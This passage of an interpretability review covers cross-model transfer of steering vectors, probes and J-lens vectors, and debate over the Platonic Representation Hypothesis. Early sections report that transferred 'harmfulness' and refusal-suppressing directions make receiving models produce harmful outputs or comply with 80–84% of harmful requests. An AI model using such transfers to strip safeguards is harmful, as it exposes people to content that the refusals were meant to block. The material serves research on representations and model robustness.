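Transfer between model families is a better test of whether a direction is more than an accident, because their training data and architectures differ more. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of success in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They transferred vectors for eleven concepts between chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, and found that these often steered the receiving model as well as its own vectors did.

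However, in their main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same examples that defined the concept, which partly builds in the result. With fewer examples than dimensions, least squares can match every example exactly. The map then turns the source model's difference of means into the receiver's, even if the two models have nothing in common. Huang and colleagues showed that random matrices don't work, but those matrices weren't fitted to the examples, so this doesn't answer the objection.

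A second experiment is fairer because it fitted each map on a concept other than harmfulness. The table shows the share of harmful outputs after steering towards harmfulness. The last two columns give one figure for each of the other two models, when that model is the source.

| Receiver | No steering | Own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
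| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

The transferred vectors still had a large effect, so the models have something in common. But in five of the six cases, the effect was much smaller than that of the receiving model's own vector, a difference the first experiment had obscured.

The choice of layers also matters. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a method that learns which layers of two models correspond. When this method transferred a refusal-suppressing direction from Llama-3.2-1B, larger Llama models complied with 80–84% of harmful requests, but two Qwen2.5 models complied with only 20–25%. Matching layers at the same relative depth instead raised the smaller Qwen model's rate to 49% but almost completely failed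 on the larger Llamas. A failed transfer may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of layer, not a difference between model families.

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) project activations from each model into a shared coordinate space defined by anchors and compare behavioural directions there. This avoids fitting a separate map for each pair of models.

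Steering strength is another complication. Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) measures success by a win rate at one chosen strength, as Pinto (2026) notes in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. Pinto compared a vector's effect on a model in ordinary chat with its effect when the model acted as an agent using tools. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A comparison between a transferred vector and a native one could depend on strength in the same way, so it should cover a range of strengths.

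Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used a small neural network to map whole activations, instead of directions, from one model to another. In the first test, a mapped activation counted as a match if, among the receiving model's activations for 20 questions, the closest was the one for the same question. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, 45–50% of mapped activations matched, compared with 5% by chance. Only 5% matched when the map went from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which has a different kind of architecture.

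The next test inserted the mapped activation into the receiving model while it generated text. With activations from Qwen2, Phi-3-mini's text matched the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none of the control trials. Even the successful matches were loose. For a question about the square of 9, Phi-3-mini produced text about the area of a triangle. Neither map into Mistral had any effect, although one of them had done best on the first test. The Phi-3-mini result is only weak evidence of transfer because there were so few trials, but the Mistral failures suggest that a map can match activations well without reproducing their effect.

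The same study found some evidence that models share correlations between words more than meanings. Most of the models had similar activations for related concepts, but only Mistral consistently had similar activations for synonyms. Related concepts would have similar activations if their words often occur together in text, even if the models represented the meanings differently. This evidence fits less well with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared representation of the world, but the test used only 12 pairs of each kind.

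### Whether probes and steering vectors fail alike

The studies above use different models and measures, so their results for probes and steering vectors are hard to compare. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests both on each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It scales every steering vector to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount, which keeps a vector from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more.

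Within each model, they first tested a range of directions between the plain difference of means and a whitened difference of means, which is close to the best linear probe. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference of means than the best directions for probing were. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it still steered the model.

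They then fitted ridge regression maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Results were similar for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question correctly, with probes keeping 89–96% and steering vectors 30–79%.

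Some of this difference comes from how AUROC works. A fall from 0.96 to 0.89 keeps 85% of the score's margin above chance, but only about 70% of the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. When Sadeghi and Becker used that distance, the carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79%. This made their advantage over steering smaller, but they still did better in 9 of 12 cases.

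The maps may also account for part of the loss, since they explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on texts about the two concepts. The 12 cases are not independent, because they come from only three models. Gemma is the source or the receiver in eight of them.

Directions transferred much worse between models under the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the share of AUROC above chance fell from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%. Gemma's differences of means kept 62–81% of their steering effect in Llama and Qwen with the correct rule, but almost none with the rule for probes. Researchers who use one rule for both probes and steering vectors could therefore mistake their own error for a disagreement between models.

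Dictionaries are harder to transfer than probes or steering vectors because they have to reproduce the whole activation, including parts that the source model may lack. A probe only has to separate two groups, and many directions can do that. To some extent, different directions can also have similar steering effects. The sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma were nearly orthogonal to Gemma's own difference-of-means vector (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02) but had 70–72% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

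## Whether models agree more in Jacobian space than in activation space

Transferring a probe or a steering vector tests one concept at a time. Researchers can also compare how two models arrange thousands of concepts relative to one another, which works even though each model has its own coordinates. Most of these comparisons have used activations, but Murphy and Brostow used J-lens vectors and tested whether a rotation maps one model's arrangement onto another's.

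### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a model trained on either might learn the same relations between the things in it.

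Huh and colleagues describe a model by how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. Their main measure of agreement between two models is mutual nearest neighbours, the share of an input's k most similar inputs that is the same in both models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions, they found that language models agree more with vision models when they are better at predicting text. They suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to learn them.

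Murphy and Brostow mainly use another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. For each model, CKA puts the similarities between all pairs of inputs into a matrix and removes the row and column averages. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices:

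CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the matrices are proportional.

Suppose a model represents four words as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and we measure similarity by cosines. Rotating all four vectors leaves every angle unchanged, so the CKA between the old and new vectors is 1. Doubling the first entry of each vector reduces the angle between the first two from 90 to 53 degrees, and the CKA falls to 0.86. A high CKA therefore requires the angles to match, while mutual nearest neighbours only requires each input to have the same closest inputs.

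### Criticism of the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for two reasons unrelated to convergence. The first is that they are wider. Independent random vectors with as many entries as there are inputs have a CKA of about 0.5, and longer vectors have an even higher CKA. The second is that larger models are deeper. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so at least one pair is more likely to score highly by chance.

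To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs so that captions no longer match images, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they describe this as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. The original argument for the hypothesis depended little on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear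 Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only a "very weak trend" with it.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to match in length.

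The evidence from neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision models and those in language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a large one, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to the test, because comparing ten neighbours in a larger collection tests much finer distinctions. But models of the same modality still agreed on this finer test, so vision and language models do seem to differ in the details.

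Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with ability levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Vision and language models still agreed much less with each other than models of the same modality did.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that matching patterns of similarity can't establish what either model represents. It suggests studying representations through the tasks that models perform. Comparing Jacobians partly does this, because it compares how changes to the activations affect the output.

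### Agreement between language models

Murphy and Brostow studied 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. They chose 1,456 words that are single tokens in every family, took each word's J-lens vector, subtracted the average vector, and computed the cosines between all pairs of vectors. They calculated the CKA for 207 pairs of models from different families.

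Their version of CKA gives unrelated models an average score of zero, which removes the effect of width. They also compared models at matching depths instead of searching for the best layers. In the first layer the agreement was 0.50, and in late layers, 87% of the way through the network, it was 0.78. The late-layer comparisons were:

| Vectors | CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 0.78 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |
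| Unembedding rows alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors through untrained layers | 0.57 |
| Activations | 0.76 |
| Activations with extreme values clipped | 0.88 |

Much of the agreement comes from the unembedding matrix, because the residual stream lets part of each unembedding row pass straight through even if the layers have learned nothing. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which describes a set of published lenses, reports that an untrained model's J-lens vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the trained model's, but only 0.008 after subtracting the part that passes straight through.

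As a control, Murphy and Brostow gave ten models random weights everywhere except the input embeddings, the unembedding and the final normalisation. Trained layers raised agreement by about 0.21 over random layers and 0.14 over the unembedding alone. When they removed whatever the unembedding could predict, agreement in late layers was still 0.54. Removing the influence of which words occur together in text reduced the original agreement only from 0.78 to 0.72. The layers between the embeddings and the unembedding therefore do contribute to agreement, but the original figure overstates their contribution.

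Activations agree across models about as well as J-lens vectors do, or better after clipping. Agreement was highest, at 0.91, when Murphy and Brostow combined the two in the covariance-weighted comparison described earlier, which measures whether two words' J-lens readings rise and fall together over real text. It fell to 0.58 when they kept the activations but replaced the Jacobian with the identity matrix. Models from different families are therefore most alike in how the directions they read relate to the activations they produce.

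The evidence that larger models keep converging is weaker. Agreement between J-lens vectors rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in model size, but most of the rise came below one billion parameters, and agreement then levelled off. For Gemma-3 models, it stayed between 0.66 and 0.71 at every size.

### One rotation for new words

If two models' J-lens vectors have the same arrangement, a rotation fitted on some words should also work for others. Murphy and Brostow tested this on 56 ordered pairs made from 17 of the models, pairing models of similar size from different families. They fitted each rotation R on 6,000 words by minimising

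Σ ‖R v_A − v_B‖²

where v_A and v_B are a word's centred J-lens vectors in the two models. They then rotated the vectors of 300 other words, none sharing a stem with the fitted ones, and used them to steer the second model.

In the middle layers, the rotated vector made its word the most likely of 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the model's own vector. A stricter test is what happens to the other 2,499 words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each pushed word, Murphy and Brostow measured these side effects, subtracted changes that occurred whichever word they pushed, and compared the ranking with the one that the model's own vector produced. The table gives the rank correlations:

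| Map for the J-lens vectors | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation reached about 92% of the best linear map's score. Most of the gap disappeared after whitening, so a general linear map adds little to a rotation beyond rescaling. A rotation fitted on shuffled words scored zero or below. The best linear map between unembedding rows scored 0.68 at both depths.

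Normalisation makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it doesn't explain why two models would have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow prove that a perfect rotation exists exactly when the two sets of J-lens vectors predict the same side effects and have proportional lengths. They conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains why this nearly holds. When they trained image classifiers without the usual normalisation, rotations worked no worse relative to the best linear map. This doesn't rule out normalisation as an explanation, because the replacement layers also favour rotations.

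The score of 0.78 compares two pushes in the same model, one with a rotated vector and one with the model's own, so it doesn't show that two models respond alike. When Murphy and Brostow pushed each model with its own J-lens vector for a word, the side effects in models from different families correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for activation vectors. This is the more direct test of whether models act on concepts in the same way. Activation vectors may do better on it because they resemble what the layers normally receive, while a J-lens vector is the steepest direction and may rarely occur.

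### From text into images

Murphy and Brostow next transferred vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into a grid of patch vectors and has no vocabulary. But the rest of the model answers in words, so Murphy and Brostow could trace the gradient of each answer word back to the patches. This gave every word a J-lens vector inside the vision encoder.

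They fitted a rotation on 1,446 words that excluded the test objects. They then subtracted the language model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL identified the object as an elephant. Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, Qwen3-VL named the new object 87% of the time, compared with 99% when they used its own vectors. A rotation of GloVe vectors, which come only from counts of words occurring together, achieved 51%, so word statistics alone could account for some but not all of the effect.

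The position of the change matters. In an image with a dog on each side, steering one half toward a new object made the model name that object only in that half on 92% of tests. Placing a real photograph of the object there had the same result on 90%.

The vector may still partly push the model to say a word. The same vector made Qwen3-VL name the new object on 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images. But Murphy and Brostow also asked questions that never named the object, such as whether it had wheels. Where the right answers for the two objects differed, the steered model answered as it would for the new object 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced such answers only 17–21% of the time.

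They also steered SDXL, which generates images from text. When they added the rotated difference between the vectors for "fish" and "wardrobe", SDXL drew a fish in response to a prompt for a photograph of a wardrobe. Across 60 pairs, the new object appeared in 55% of images with the rotation, compared with 66% with the best linear map and 89% with SDXL's own vectors. They added the vectors to the output of SDXL's text encoders, so this is weaker evidence about vision than it appears. The test also doesn't compare two J-spaces, because SDXL's vectors were activations rather than J-lens vectors.

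### Classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which could have taught them to match the arrangement of words. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers trained only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes, without ever seeing the class names. Each class has a row of weights in the last layer, so the Jacobian gives it a J-lens vector, just as it does for a word.

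The J-lens vectors of these classifiers and the 23 language models had a CKA of 0.34 across 161 class names, well above chance but less than half the agreement between language models. A rotation fitted on other classes worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models. Rotated vectors from language models raised the intended class's score, relative to the other classes, by 3.10 nats, which multiplies its odds by about 20. In the opposite direction, the increase was 3.11 nats.

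The transferred vectors had only 23% and 20% of the effect of the receiving models' own vectors, which was 13.5 and 15.7 nats. The best linear map did little better, at 27% and 23%. In the classifiers, about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The models therefore share broad categories more than exact classes, much as Koepke and colleagues found with activations.

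With the best linear map, the effect on the classifiers hardly changed with the language model's size, staying between 3.4 and 4.0 nats from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis would predict an increase. These models do share structure, but the experiment gives no sign that larger language models share more of it with vision models.

J-lens vectors transferred better between video classifiers that assign clips to numbered actions. Steering with another model's rotated vector made the intended action the top prediction on 48–68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for a shuffled rotation. One of the models was a convolutional network, so the result isn't limited to transformers. On 40 actions, agreement between the video models and language models was 2.6 times as high for J-lens vectors as for activations.

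### The same tests with activations

Murphy and Brostow repeated most of the transfers with activation vectors. For a language model, a word's activation vector is the average activation over short texts that end with that word.

| Transfer by rotation | J-lens vectors | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Between language models, match of side effects | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Into Qwen3-VL, names the new object | 80% | 41% |
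| Into Qwen3-VL, activations from clean photographs | 58% | 47% |
| Into SDXL, draws the new object | 55% | 51% |
| Language model to image classifier, share of own effect | 23% | 26% |
| Image classifier to language model, share of own effect | 20% | 44% |

J-space has a clear advantage only in Qwen3-VL, and much of it comes from the difficulty of getting good activation vectors there. In the first comparison, the activation vector for an object was the average over photographs whose captions mentioned it, and these usually showed other things too. Using photographs cropped to single objects, with a different set of 155 words for fitting, reduced the gap from 39 points to 11. The J-lens still has a practical advantage, because it gives every word a vector without requiring a collection of clean photographs.

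The percentages in the last two rows make activations look better than they are, because each is relative to the effect of the receiver's own vector of the same kind. The classifiers' own activation vectors raised the intended class by 9.6 nats, and the language models' own activation vectors raised the intended word by 6.9 nats. Transferred activations therefore had effects of about 2.5 and 3.0 nats, slightly less than transferred J-lens vectors. Neither method is clearly better at steering between classifiers and language models.

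Activations can also carry concepts that have no single-token name. Murphy and Brostow took vectors for seven character traits from four chat models and transferred them with a rotation fitted only on the activations of ordinary words. The transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

### Models without a trained vocabulary

The two kinds of agreement differ most clearly in self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels. Murphy and Brostow took 14 such models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families and trained a linear classifier on top of each, leaving the models unchanged. The overlap with language models' nearest neighbours was 0.215 for activations but only 0.140 for J-lens vectors. Replacing the trained layers with random ones and refitting the classifier raised the J-lens overlap to 0.174, so the trained layers made the J-lens vectors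 agree less. This agreement also declined as the models grew.

The linear classifier in this test is a probe. Propagating its weights back through the network gives the directions that affect the probe's answer, but the network never learned to produce that answer. An observer can find the concept in the activations even though the model has no output of its own for the J-lens to start from.

CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match images with captions, have a similar problem. They score an image by comparing its vector with a text encoder's vector for each word. CKA was 0.41–0.64 between trained image encoders. It was 0.40–0.77 between image encoders with random weights, as long as the text encoders were trained, so the agreement came from the text encoders.

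J-space agreement thus seems to need a shared output vocabulary, a set of concepts that both models have learned to output. The outputs don't have to be words, since the image classifiers produced only class numbers, which people named later. But giving both models the same list of names isn't enough, because the DINO models also had one.

V-JEPA 2, a video model, shows that an encoder doesn't have to learn from labels for models to agree in Jacobian space. Its encoder learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, and Meta then trained a classifier on top without changing the encoder. The model's J-lens vectors agreed with those of supervised video models as much as the supervised models' vectors agreed with each other. Randomising the encoder sharply reduced the agreement, so the classifier can't account for all of it. The result may differ from DINO's because this classifier has four attention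 layers as well as a linear one, or because V-JEPA 2 was compared with other video models instead of language models.

A shared vocabulary can also replace the fitted map. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model sends another the 32 tokens with the highest J-lens readings at each step of its reasoning, and the receiving model rebuilds an activation from its own J-lens vectors for those tokens. Qwen3-8B also sent Llama-3.2-3B a separate message based on Qwen's predicted next tokens. On 198 difficult science questions, Llama answered an average of 71 correctly with that message alone, 75 with the J-lens readings added, and 69 when the added readings came from a different question. These differences are small for a test of this size, so they are only weak evidence that the readings carry useful information between model families.
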